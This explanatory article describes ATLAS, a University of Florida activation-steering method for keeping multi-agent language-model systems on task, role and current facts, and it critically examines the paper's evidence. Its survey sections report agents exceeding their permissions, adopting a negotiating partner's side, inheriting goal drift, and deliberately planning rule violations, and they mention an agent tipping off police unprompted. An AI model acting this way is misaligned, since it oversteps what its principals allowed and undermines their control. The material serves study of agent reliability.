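# ATLAS: a University of Florida system for keeping AI agents on task

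## What did the University of Florida announce?

ATLAS is a system for keeping AI agents on task. An agent is a language model that works through a job over many steps, using software tools, stored notes or messages to other agents. Over a long job, an agent can drift from its objective, take on another agent's work, or rely on facts that have since changed. ATLAS reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, and adjusts them so that the output stays closer to the agent's task, its role and the current facts. Sumit Jha, a professor of computer science at the University of Florida, developed it with Vishal Pramanik, Maisha Maliha and Susmit Jha. The name stands for Algebraic Task–role Locking with Adaptive Spectral Memory. Unrelated systems share the acronym, including the travel planner in Somesh Jha and Choi's *ATLAS* (2025).

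The University of Florida announced ATLAS on 29 October 2026 in a news article, *Engineering researcher seeks to prevent AI agents from going rogue*, which quotes Sumit Jha at length. Its main claim is that ATLAS can detect when a model is starting to stray from its task and correct it without retraining it or slowing it down. According to Jha, an agent can start to go wrong internally before its text looks wrong. ATLAS is supposed to correct the agent at that stage, before it sends its next message and other agents build on the mistake. The university contrasts this with existing methods, which mostly check an agent's answers afterwards or manage a team of agents from outside through prompts, retrieval systems and rules.

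The article also mentions recent incidents, including agents accessing government websites and an Anthropic model sending a police department an anonymous tip about an unsolved murder. The university does not claim that ATLAS would have stopped either.

Jha illustrates the problem with an agent whose operator tells it at the start that it is a doctor and should treat patients. By the seventh day, that instruction is "just one of the millions of things it has been told", and the agent loses track of it. Jha calls this "role decoherence". He compares ATLAS to an internal compass that keeps reinforcing the answers to three questions: what the mission is, what this agent is responsible for, and what is true right now. *Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, calls the loss of these answers task drift, role drift and state staleness, respectively.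 State staleness means using shared information that something newer has replaced.

Jha explains how ATLAS works by analogy with an MRI scan. A first scan of the agent's network looks like a doctor's brain, and a later one looks like a race car driver's. ATLAS compares the two and calculates the smallest set of changes that would bring the doctor back. If the agent is still fully a doctor, ATLAS does nothing; if it is 99% doctor and 1% driver, ATLAS removes the 1%. The percentages are illustrative, and the article contains no measurements. The paper reports measurements, but it only partly supports this description.

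### The authors and the paper

Pramanik, the first author, is a doctoral student who began work under Sumit Jha in 2025, after two years as a firmware engineer at Intel. He researches interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and the security of language models. The four authors previously wrote a workshop paper on jailbreaking, which is getting a model past its safety training. With Nathaniel Bastian and Alvaro Velasquez, they also wrote *NSF-CoT* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning steps match what it relied on for its answer.

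The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading conference in the field, accepted the ATLAS paper for its 2026 meeting in Budapest, which ended on the day of the announcement. LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* gives a submission deadline of 25 May and a notification date of 20 August. EMNLP divides accepted papers between its main conference and Findings, a companion publication for sound work that the main programme leaves out. The British text-mining centre NaCTeM (2026) had four papers in the main conference and one in Findings. The University of Florida did not specify which one accepted the ATLAS paper. Peer reviewers assess papers for both, but they do not normally rerun the experiments.

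The authors posted the full text on the preprint server arXiv on 4 November 2026. They mention a supplementary code release that contains the complete instructions for every agent in their experiments. By early December, only a month after the posting, no public repository for that code had appeared, nor had any independent replication or published comment from other researchers.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

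A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token is for a given text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a message, the software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats this until the message is complete. Pramanik and colleagues had the software pick the most probable token every time, which removes most of the chance variation between runs.

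How the network responds to a text depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers set during training, and they don't change with the text the network is given. The ATLAS team did most of its detailed analysis on Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about eight billion weights. Retraining a model means changing its weights, which takes a lot of data and computing time for a large model.

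Qwen3-8B's weights are arranged in 36 layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer in turn revises the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank", for example, enters the network as the same list in every text, but after some layers the list differs according to whether the preceding words were about a river or a loan. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the most recent token into probabilities for the next token.

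The network keeps the same weights for every text but computes new hidden states each time. ATLAS changes the hidden states at one layer near the middle of the network and leaves the weights alone. Jha's MRI scan is a reading of those hidden states.

### Directions, subspaces and steering

A list of numbers is also a vector, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Three numbers give an arrow in ordinary space, and the same arithmetic applies to 4,096 numbers, though nobody can draw that arrow. Interpretability researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as its language, tone or subject, correspond roughly to directions in this 4,096-dimensional space. The more strongly a text has a property, the further its hidden states extend along that property's direction.

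Suppose that a very small model had hidden states of only three numbers, and that medical work corresponded to the direction (1, 0, 0). On the first day the agent's hidden state is (6, 3, 2). Its length is √(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7. To find its component along the medical direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

6 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 6

The cosine similarity between the hidden state and the direction is the component divided by the length, which is 6/7, or about 0.86. It is 1 when the hidden state points exactly along the direction and 0 when no part of it does. If the hidden state a week later is (2, 3, 6), its length is still 7, but its component along the medical direction has fallen to 2 and the similarity to about 0.29, which corresponds to the second scan looking less like a doctor in Jha's analogy.

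One direction is rarely enough to represent a whole job description. Several directions span a subspace, which contains every combination of them. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the flat plane of all vectors whose third number is zero. The part of the hidden state (2, 3, 6) that lies in this plane is (2, 3, 0), which has a length of about 3.61. Dividing this by the hidden state's length, 7, gives a similarity of about 0.52. Pramanik and colleagues measure drift by building one subspace for the task, one for each agent's role and one for the shared facts, and comparing the agent's hidden states with all three.

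Steering means changing hidden states while the model generates text. In the example, doubling the component along the medical direction turns (2, 3, 6) into (4, 3, 6) and raises the similarity from 0.29 to 0.51. Doubling keeps the numbers simple, but ATLAS makes much smaller changes. The later layers then work from the altered list, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Activation addition, an older and simpler technique, gets such a direction from two contrasting prompts. Researchers run both prompts through a model, subtract one set of hidden states from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden states during later generation. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can switch it off at any moment.

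Steering also helps to test whether a model uses a direction. Medical texts might lie along a certain direction that the later layers don't use, and then a push along it should change the output very little. If the output changes in the expected way, and a push of the same size in a random direction doesn't have that effect, the direction probably helps produce the model's text.

All of this requires access to the inside of the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B, run it on their own machines, and read or change any hidden state. Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, exchange only text with the company's servers and have no access to the hidden states, so only the company could steer the model. Pramanik and colleagues tested ATLAS only on open-weight models and included this restriction in their paper's full title, which ends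 with "Open-Weight Multi-Agent AI".

### Agents and teams

An agent consists of a language model, called its backbone, and a program around it. The program gives the model a text containing the agent's instructions, the history of the job so far and any notes retrieved from storage, and the model writes a reply. If the reply calls for an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. The cycle then repeats. Each message or action counts as one turn.

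The backbone's weights do not change between turns, so the model does not learn its job as a new employee would. The agent in Jha's example is a doctor because of a passage in the text that the program supplies at every turn. That passage can become a very small part of the text. Pramanik and colleagues gave each experimental run a budget of 128,000 tokens, shared among all the agents, and a 50-token job description would take up 0.04% of it.

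Agents in a team divide the work and exchange messages, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. The first team that Pramanik and colleagues tested has ten members. A Coordinator receives everything the user writes and passes it to the right agent. A Planner breaks the objective into steps, and an Executor carries them out and produces the final answer. Only the Memory-Writer may add, change or delete entries in the team's shared record of facts, and the Memory-Reader looks things up there for the others. The remaining five check plans and results, direct queries to outside sources, condense the conversation every 20 turns, and watch for breaches of the rules.

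All ten agents run on the same backbone with identical weights. They differ in their instructions, which set out what each agent may and may not do. This strict division of labour makes mistakes easier to trace. For example, if a fact the user mentioned never reaches the shared record, the Memory-Writer is at fault, because no other agent is allowed to store it.

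## How do AI agents lose track of their task, role and facts?

Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ten-agent conversation in which three agents go wrong at turn 47. The Memory-Writer, whose job is to maintain the shared record, starts answering the user's questions itself. The Planner relies on a budget figure that the team replaced 12 turns earlier. The Coordinator routes work towards an objective that is no longer current.

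The Coordinator's mistake is an example of task drift, the Memory-Writer's of role drift, and the Planner's of state staleness. Role drift is any departure from the responsibilities and permissions in an agent's instructions. Whether behavior counts as any of these failures depends on the current situation. For example, a Coordinator has drifted if it keeps pursuing an old objective after the user sets a new one, but not if it switches to the new one.

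It can be hard to tell when drift begins. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift. Distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives, is still an open problem. A conversation can also move away from what the user wanted even though each step looks correct, which *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* calls intent drift.

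Pramanik and colleagues propose that the three failures share one cause, which is that the agent's hidden states move away from the directions that represent its task, its role and the current facts. If that is right, a single correction inside the model could treat all three, which otherwise seem to need separate remedies: reminders of the objective, enforced permissions and a better record of facts. In the turn-47 example, similarity with the role directions fell from 0.83 to 0.39 over five turns, and similarity with the task and state directions declined in parallel.

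### The pilot study

To test the idea on a larger scale, Pramanik and colleagues generated 200 conversations with a team of ten agents running on Qwen3-8B. The agents planned projects, debated, combined information from several sources and made series of decisions. The conversations contain 14,832 labelled turns, an average of about 74 per conversation. The researchers also say that every conversation has more than 100 turns, and they do not explain the difference.

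For each turn, the researchers compared the agent's hidden state at one middle layer with three subspaces, called anchors. They had computed the anchors by running texts about the task, the role and the shared facts through the same model. The turn's anchor alignment is the average of the cosine similarities between the hidden state and the three anchors.

Three other language models then judged each turn: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw the dialogue, the current task, the agent's role and permissions, and the current shared facts. It decided separately whether the turn showed task drift, role drift or state staleness, and the majority decision became the label. A turn counted as drifted if it had at least one of these failures, and otherwise as coherent.

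The judges agreed well with each other on a sample of 500 turns, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people with graduate-level research training also labelled 200 randomly chosen turns without seeing the judges' decisions. They agreed with each other on 91.0% of turns (kappa 0.82), and their consensus matched the judges' majority on 89.5% (kappa 0.79). Most disagreements, among both models and people, were about agents that did something useful outside their authority.

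Alignment was much lower on drifted turns, by a similar amount for each anchor:

| Anchor | Coherent turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Role | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| State | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The failures also tended to occur together. The correlation was 0.78 between task drift and role drift, 0.74 between task drift and staleness, and 0.72 between role drift and staleness. If task drift and role drift each affected 30% of turns, for example, a correlation of 0.78 would mean that about 85% of the turns with one also had the other. 87% of failures came within two turns of the average alignment falling below 0.55.

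### One cause or several?

These results could have one shared cause or several separate ones, and it is hard to tell which partly because the three alignment scores overlap. If the task, role and state directions were at right angles to one another, the squares of the three similarities could add up to at most 1. On coherent turns they add up to about 1.94 (0.82² + 0.80² + 0.79²), so the anchors must have a lot in common, as expected when all three texts describe the same project. Pramanik and colleagues keep the overlap on purpose, because a Planner's next step depends on its task, its role and the latest facts at once. As a result, a hidden state that moves away from the shared directions will score lower on all three anchors, whichever mistake the agent makes.

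Turns with only one failure would better test whether the failures have separate causes or a shared one. If a Planner cites an old budget but otherwise does its job, separate causes would produce a fall mainly on the state anchor, while a shared cause would produce a fall on all three anchors. The published averages combine all drifted turns, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

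The correlations between labels are similarly weak evidence that the failures have a common origin. The same judges assessed all three failures on the same turn, and a judge that had found one may have been more likely to find another. A single message can also meet all three definitions. For example, a Memory-Writer that answers a user's question about an abandoned plan with an outdated figure has left its role, lost the objective and used stale information. The human audit makes the labels more credible, but the annotators used the same definitions, so their labels could overlap for the same reason.

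Pramanik and colleagues use the 87% figure to argue that the internal change precedes the failures, but their wording varies. In one place they say the failures occur within two turns "of" the fall below 0.55, which could include failures before the fall, and in another they say within two turns "after" it.

The figure also lacks a comparison, because the paper doesn't report how often alignment fell below 0.55 without a failure (the false-alarm rate). It omits the share of turns that drifted, but the human audit allows a rough estimate. Agreement of 89.5% with a kappa of 0.79 implies that chance would have produced 50% agreement, since (0.895 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.79. If each turn had a single yes-or-no label, the people, the judges or both labelled about half of the turns as drifted. With failures that common, alignment may cross the threshold often, which would put many turns close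 to a crossing by coincidence. If it fell below 0.55 once every six turns, for example, 83% of turns would lie within two turns of a crossing, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Even if low alignment were a reliable early signal of drift, it could be a symptom of drift rather than its cause. A model computes its hidden states from the text it is processing, so when a Memory-Writer starts answering questions, its hidden states will probably look more like question-answering and less like record-keeping, whatever prompted the change.

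The authors call the shared cause "a hypothesis supported by diagnostic, temporal, and interventional evidence", not a causal claim established from correlation alone. For the interventional evidence, they changed hidden states and measured the effect on the team's scores. Those experiments can show that the model uses the anchor directions, but it might use them even if drift has many causes. Steering also raised the alignment score by 0.31, but it pushes hidden states towards the same anchors that the score uses.

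Researchers who sort failures by what agents visibly do have found more variety. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had six experts examine seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for the same failure because the causes of a failure can interact.

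### Failures that occur separately

Several studies of agents' behaviour have found that an agent that loses track of its role does not usually lose track of its task too, which suggests that the three failures do not have a single cause.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions when nobody is attacking them. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email could use the contact record it already had, or search a manager's mailbox for more material. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, those that completed more tasks generally exceeded their permissions more often.

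Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs and exceeded its permissions in 57%. It completed the task within its permissions in only 40% of runs, so in about 52% it completed the task but exceeded them, which is role drift without task drift. Most of the overstepping was collecting too much data early in a run, so gradual forgetting of the instructions is an unlikely explanation. Cao and colleagues put a temptation to overstep in every task, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

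Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, found a different kind of role loss in conversations between two agents. A customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract, and each had its own instructions and private information. Sometimes one agent, usually the customer, began to talk and decide like its partner. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations and used GPT-4o to detect this echoing. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

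Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. The researchers counted only conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were 93% of the total, so measuring task completion alone would not have revealed any of these cases. A completed deal could still be worse for the customer, since a customer agent that adopts the hotel's perspective may accept a higher price. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer did not solve the problem. Making it state its role in every message reduced the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested. Doctor and patient agents, the setting closest to Jha's illustration, kept their roles better than buyers and sellers. The researchers suggest that the clear difference in authority may protect them.

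Agents can also depart from an objective they still recognise. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise the profit of a simulated investment fund, while messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in greener companies. The drift score for a fully invested fund is the share of its money in stocks that conflict with the goal, from 0 (perfect adherence) to 1 (complete drift). Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at about 0 for 30 steps.

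The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. In a harder version, the instructions called for low emissions first and profit after a certain threshold. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini responded to the change in goal by putting new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the green stocks they already held. The agents did better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first. Menon and colleagues suspect this was mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

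Inherited drift is especially relevant to teams, where agents constantly read each other's messages. It may also be hard to attribute to one agent's hidden states, because the misleading material is in the text the agent receives.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that drift depends on what the agent is told to do. They gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and placed comments in the code with arguments against the rule. They tested three pairs of values in both directions, with ten runs each. When the rule was to favour speed and the comments gave reasons to favour security, GPT-5 mini went from almost no violations to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the two values were swapped.

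The difference between the two rules suggests that values from the model's training also matter, since both rules should have faded if the growing length of the text were the only cause. A second model read the transcripts and found that GPT-5 mini had not forgotten the rule, because it had explicitly planned these violations. The codebases were small, though, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two values.

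State staleness can also arise outside the model. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes shared records in which contradicted entries stay active or new facts take time to reach other agents. An agent that uses an old figure from such a record has stale information even if its hidden states are aligned with what it was told.

Models also make mistakes when the newer information is available to them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,200 questions about 400 situations in which something had changed, with up to 150,000 tokens of background. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the user's questions. They also struggled to see that one change can invalidate other facts, such as a person's commute after a move to another city.

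### Does drift grow over time?

Drift can be gradual, as in Jha's example of a doctor who has forgotten the role by the seventh day. When Pramanik and colleagues tracked longer conversations without ATLAS, alignment declined on all three anchors, most sharply for the role. But drift came sooner in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, where echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, only a few messages after the instructions.

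The decline can also be uneven. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear link to how full the model's context is. The survey also describes a more mechanical cause of goal drift, in which software that compresses an agent's history to save space can silently erase part of it. The regular summaries in the ATLAS team's conversations could carry the same risk.

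Drift can also level off. *Drift No More? Context Equilibria in Multi-Turn LLM Interactions* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the similarly titled ATLAS paper, compared three small or older open-weight models with GPT-4.1. At each turn, it measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token diverged from GPT-4.1's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one experiment, where the models played customers of a shop or an airline, their divergence fluctuated within a narrow band instead of growing.

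Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well they kept to the goal, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the reminders, these ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

To estimate where drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = *a* + *b* × current divergence

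The change is zero when the divergence equals −*a*/*b*, which the researchers call the equilibrium. With reminders, the equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. However, four of the six fitted values of *b* lie between −0.95 and −1.25, and random variation around a fixed average would also be expected to give a value of −1. Drift did not build up in either case, but the conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two experiments, while ATLAS's test runs could last up to 200 turns.

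### Which models drift?

No model in these studies drifted everywhere, and few resisted in every test they took. The results depend heavily on the kind of pressure:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently kept or recovered its goal in the simulated fund (Menon and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 | Echoed its partner in 2–10% of negotiations (Shekkizhar and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 mini | Kept its profit goal after taking over a drifted fund (Menon and colleagues), but abandoned coding rules that conflicted with security or privacy (Saebo and colleagues) |
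| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exceeded its permissions in 57% of runs (Cao and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resisted direct pressure, but its standard version ignored a changed goal (Menon and colleagues) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rarely broke coding rules unless comments argued for privacy or security (Saebo and colleagues) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Drifted little overall, but sometimes exported personal data against its instructions when comments argued for it (Saebo and colleagues) |
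| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Echoed its partner in 64–73% of negotiations (Shekkizhar and colleagues) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Exceeded its permissions in 61% of runs (Cao and colleagues) |

GPT-5.1 has the best record, but most of the evidence comes from a single research design. A model can also have a low drift rate because it does very little. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its permissions in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of its tasks.

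Letting a model reason at length before it answers helped in some tests. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the changed goal that the standard version ignored. But in the negotiations, reasoning models echoed their partners in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and increasing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026 or Qwen3-8B, the model used in the ATLAS pilot study. The closest match to Qwen3-8B is Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it completed 91% of its tasks and exceeded its permissions in 46.5% of runs.

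## How does ATLAS change a model's internal state?

Before the agents start work, Pramanik and colleagues choose one layer of the model and compute the initial anchors. At every turn, the software combines the active agent's three anchors into a single matrix and uses it to adjust the hidden state of each token as the agent writes. It updates the state anchor once the message is complete.

### Choosing a layer

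Pramanik and colleagues looked for a layer whose hidden states show whether a text is on task. They considered only the middle third of the network, layers 12 to 24 in Qwen3-8B. At each of these layers, they collected hidden states from 500 conversations, in which some continuations kept to the task and others did not, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state by a fitted coefficient and adds the results. A high total means the text is probably on task.

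They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random on-task continuation higher than a random off-task one. Guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the probe at layer 18 scored highest, at 0.91. They used the same procedure to select layer 28 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (0.89) and layer 24 for Microsoft's Phi-4 (0.90).

The exact layer does not seem to matter much. A shift of up to two layers in either direction changed Qwen3-8B's average score on the main memory benchmark by less than 0.8 points. However, the probe only learned to recognise departures from the task, and the model may represent roles or current facts more clearly at another layer.

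### Turning texts into directions

To build an anchor, the software runs a text, such as a role description, through the model and stores every token's hidden state at the chosen layer. A text of 200 tokens gives a matrix *X* with 4,096 rows and 200 columns. ATLAS then applies a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the main directions in such a matrix:

*X* = *U S W*ᵀ

The columns of *U* are directions at right angles to one another. The first is the direction along which the 200 hidden states have the largest components, measured by the sum of their squares. The second has the largest sum among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. *S* contains the singular values, whose squares are those sums. *W* records how much of each direction each token contains, and ATLAS does not use it. The ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.

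ATLAS keeps just enough directions to cover 90% of the total. For example, if the first four accounted for 60%, 20%, 8% and 5%, it would keep all four, because the first three add up to only 88%. In practice, an anchor has between 5 and 30 directions.

This procedure finds what is large in the hidden states of a role description, which may differ from what is specific to that role. Hidden states have a lot in common whatever the text is about, and the formula does not subtract an average to remove what they share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) treats each hidden state as the sum of a part specific to the behaviour, some noise and a bias that all texts share, and removes the bias before steering. Without that step, the task, role and state anchors could overlap partly because all three contain the bias. The bias could also account for part of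 the high similarity on coherent turns, but it can't explain why similarity was so much lower on drifted ones.

The first token of a text is an extreme case. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies a few tokens whose hidden states contain values that are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal and almost the same in every text. In Qwen3-8B, these values appear at layer 7 and persist until the last two layers, so they are present at layer 18. If the first token's hidden state were 100 times as long as the others in a 500-token text, it would account for 95% of the sum of squares, and a single direction would satisfy the 90% rule. Pramanik and colleagues report at least five directions, so they probably excluded or rescaled such tokens, although they do not describe doing so.

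### Combining the anchors

An anchor's directions form the matrix *U*, and the product *UU*ᵀ is a filter. It keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the anchor's subspace and removes the rest. In the earlier three-number example, the filter for the flat plane turns (2, 3, 6) into (2, 3, 0). The anchor kernel *K* is a weighted sum of three filters:

*K* = *w*(task) *U*(task)*U*(task)ᵀ + *w*(role) *U*(role)*U*(role)ᵀ + *w*(state) *V*Σ*V*ᵀ

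The three weights *w* add up to 1. Pramanik and colleagues give the state weight as one third, and the calculations below assume the same for the other two. *V* contains the state anchor's directions, which change during the job. Σ assigns each direction an importance, so recent information can count for more than old information. Each agent has its own kernel because each has its own role.

Multiplying a vector by *K* usually changes both its length and its direction. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, it changes only the length, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The anchors strongly support directions with high eigenvalues. The paper describes *K* as "positive-semidefinite", which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative, so the steering can strengthen a direction or leave it unchanged but never weaken it.

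A direction has a larger eigenvalue when more anchors share it. With equal weights and full importance for the state directions, the eigenvalue is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 for a direction in all three anchors, 2/3 for a direction in two, 1/3 for a direction in one, and 0 for a direction outside all of them. Real anchors usually overlap only partly. If a task direction and a role direction have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and nothing else overlaps with them, the kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/2 for the direction halfway between them and 1/6 for the direction of their difference.

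Pramanik and colleagues kept the overlap between the three anchors so that directions serving all three purposes get the most support. Making the anchors orthogonal (at right angles to one another) would have removed the overlap. A direction common to all three would then belong to only one of them, and its eigenvalue would fall from 1 to 1/3. A version with orthogonal anchors scored lower in the team's tests.

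### The small-matrix shortcut

*K* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million entries, and finding its eigenvectors directly would be slow. But it has few non-zero eigenvalues, because it is made from at most a few dozen directions. ATLAS places all of these directions side by side in a narrow matrix *F*, after multiplying each by the square root of its weight (and, for state directions, of its importance). Then

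*K* = *FF*ᵀ

If *F* has *p* columns, the reversed product *G* = *F*ᵀ*F* is only *p* × *p*. Pramanik and colleagues put *p* at no more than 60, so *G* has at most 3,600 entries. *G* has the same non-zero eigenvalues as *K*. If *z* is an eigenvector of *G* with eigenvalue λ, then *F*ᵀ*Fz* = λ*z*. Multiplying both sides by *F* gives *FF*ᵀ(*Fz*) = λ(*Fz*), so *Fz* is an eigenvector of *K* with the same eigenvalue. The software therefore finds the eigenvectors of *G* and multiplies them by *F* to get those of *K*.

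The number of operations falls from about *d*³ to about *dp*² + *p*³, where *d* is 4,096. With *p* = 60, it falls from 69 billion to 15 million, consistent with the researchers' figure of a roughly 4,500-fold reduction. The limit of 60 looks slightly too low, since three anchors with 30 directions each would give 90, but even 90 would reduce the number of operations about 2,000-fold.

Steering a token takes even less computation. The software can multiply the hidden state by *F*ᵀ and then by *F*, which takes about half a million multiplications. Running Qwen3-8B for one token takes roughly eight billion, one per weight.

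### The coherence score

The coherence score measures how much of a hidden state *h* lies along directions with high eigenvalues:

*C*(*h*) = *h*ᵀ*Kh* / ‖*h*‖²

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. Let *p*ⱼ be the share of the squared length that lies along eigenvector *j*, and λⱼ its eigenvalue. Then

*C*(*h*) = λ₁*p*₁ + λ₂*p*₂ + λ₃*p*₃ + …

Counting the directions with eigenvalue 0, the shares add up to 1, so the score is an average of the eigenvalues weighted by these shares. The score is 1 for a hidden state that lies entirely in directions common to all three anchors and 0 for one that lies entirely outside all three anchors.

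When every state direction has full importance and the weights are equal, the score *C* is the average of the three squared cosine similarities. In that case, the pilot study's average alignment figures correspond to a score of about 0.65 for coherent turns and about 0.19 for drifted ones. These are estimates, because an exact score would require squaring the individual similarities before averaging them.

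### The steering step

For each token, ATLAS replaces the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = (*I* + α*K*) *h*

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, so the formula keeps the hidden state and adds α times its filtered version. The steering strength α is 0.15 by default. The component of *h* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 + αλ. ATLAS applies the formula to every token, without first checking whether the agent has drifted.

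The following example is not from the paper but uses its formula. Suppose that a quarter of a hidden state's squared length lies along a direction common to all three anchors, a quarter along one that two share, a quarter along one that belongs to a single anchor, and a quarter outside them:

| Anchors that contain the direction | Eigenvalue | Multiplier | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
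| Three | 1 | 1.15 | 25% | 28.5% |
| Two | 2/3 | 1.10 | 25% | 26.1% |
| One | 1/3 | 1.05 | 25% | 23.8% |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 21.6% |

The coherence score before steering is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.500. To get the new score, one squares the multipliers, because the shares refer to squared length. The squares are 1.3225, 1.21, 1.1025 and 1, which add up to 4.635. The score becomes

(1 × 1.3225 + 2/3 × 1.21 + 1/3 × 1.1025) / 4.635 ≈ 0.539

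The component outside the anchors stays the same size, but its share falls because the other components grow. The hidden state becomes 7.6% longer and turns by about three degrees.

The change in direction matters more than the change in length. Like many recent models, Qwen3-8B rescales each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to a layer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists this step as RMSNorm with pre-normalization. The next layer therefore receives the same input whether *h* is long or short, as the formula given by Sun and colleagues shows. Length still has a small effect because each layer adds its result to the original hidden state, and the same addition changes a longer vector less.

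ATLAS also limits the steering strength to the smaller of α and ξ/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and ξ is 0.15, so no component can grow by more than 15%. If no state direction has an importance above 1, then λ₁ is at most 1 and ξ/λ₁ is at least 0.15, so this limit should never take effect at the default settings. Raising ξ to 0.20 should then change nothing. When Pramanik and colleagues tried it, they got an average of 53.9 instead of 54.1, a difference small enough to come from variation between runs.

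The 15% limit implies that one adjustment can turn a hidden state by at most four degrees. That would raise a similarity of 0.43, the average on drifted turns, to at most 0.49. The adjustments also do not accumulate at layer 18 from one token to the next. The model computes each token's hidden state there from the earlier layers, which ATLAS does not change, so past steering can affect it only through the text the agents have written. Most of the 0.31 improvement in alignment that Pramanik and colleagues measured must therefore come from something else, such as differences in what the agents wrote or changes in the state anchor itself.

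### What the theorem guarantees

Pramanik and colleagues prove that steering never lowers the coherence score. For any hidden state other than zero and any strength *a* of zero or more,

*C*((*I* + *aK*) *h*) ≥ *C*(*h*)

The proof treats the score as an average of eigenvalues, with the shares *p*ⱼ as weights. Steering multiplies each weight by (1 + *a*λⱼ)² and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Higher eigenvalues get larger multipliers, so the average can't fall. More precisely, the increase equals

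Cov(λ, (1 + *a*λ)²) / E[(1 + *a*λ)²]

where E is the average under the original shares and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Since (1 + *a*λ)² never decreases as λ increases, the covariance can't be negative, a result known as Chebyshev's association inequality. In the worked example the covariance is 0.0448 and the average multiplier is 1.159, which gives the increase of 0.039.

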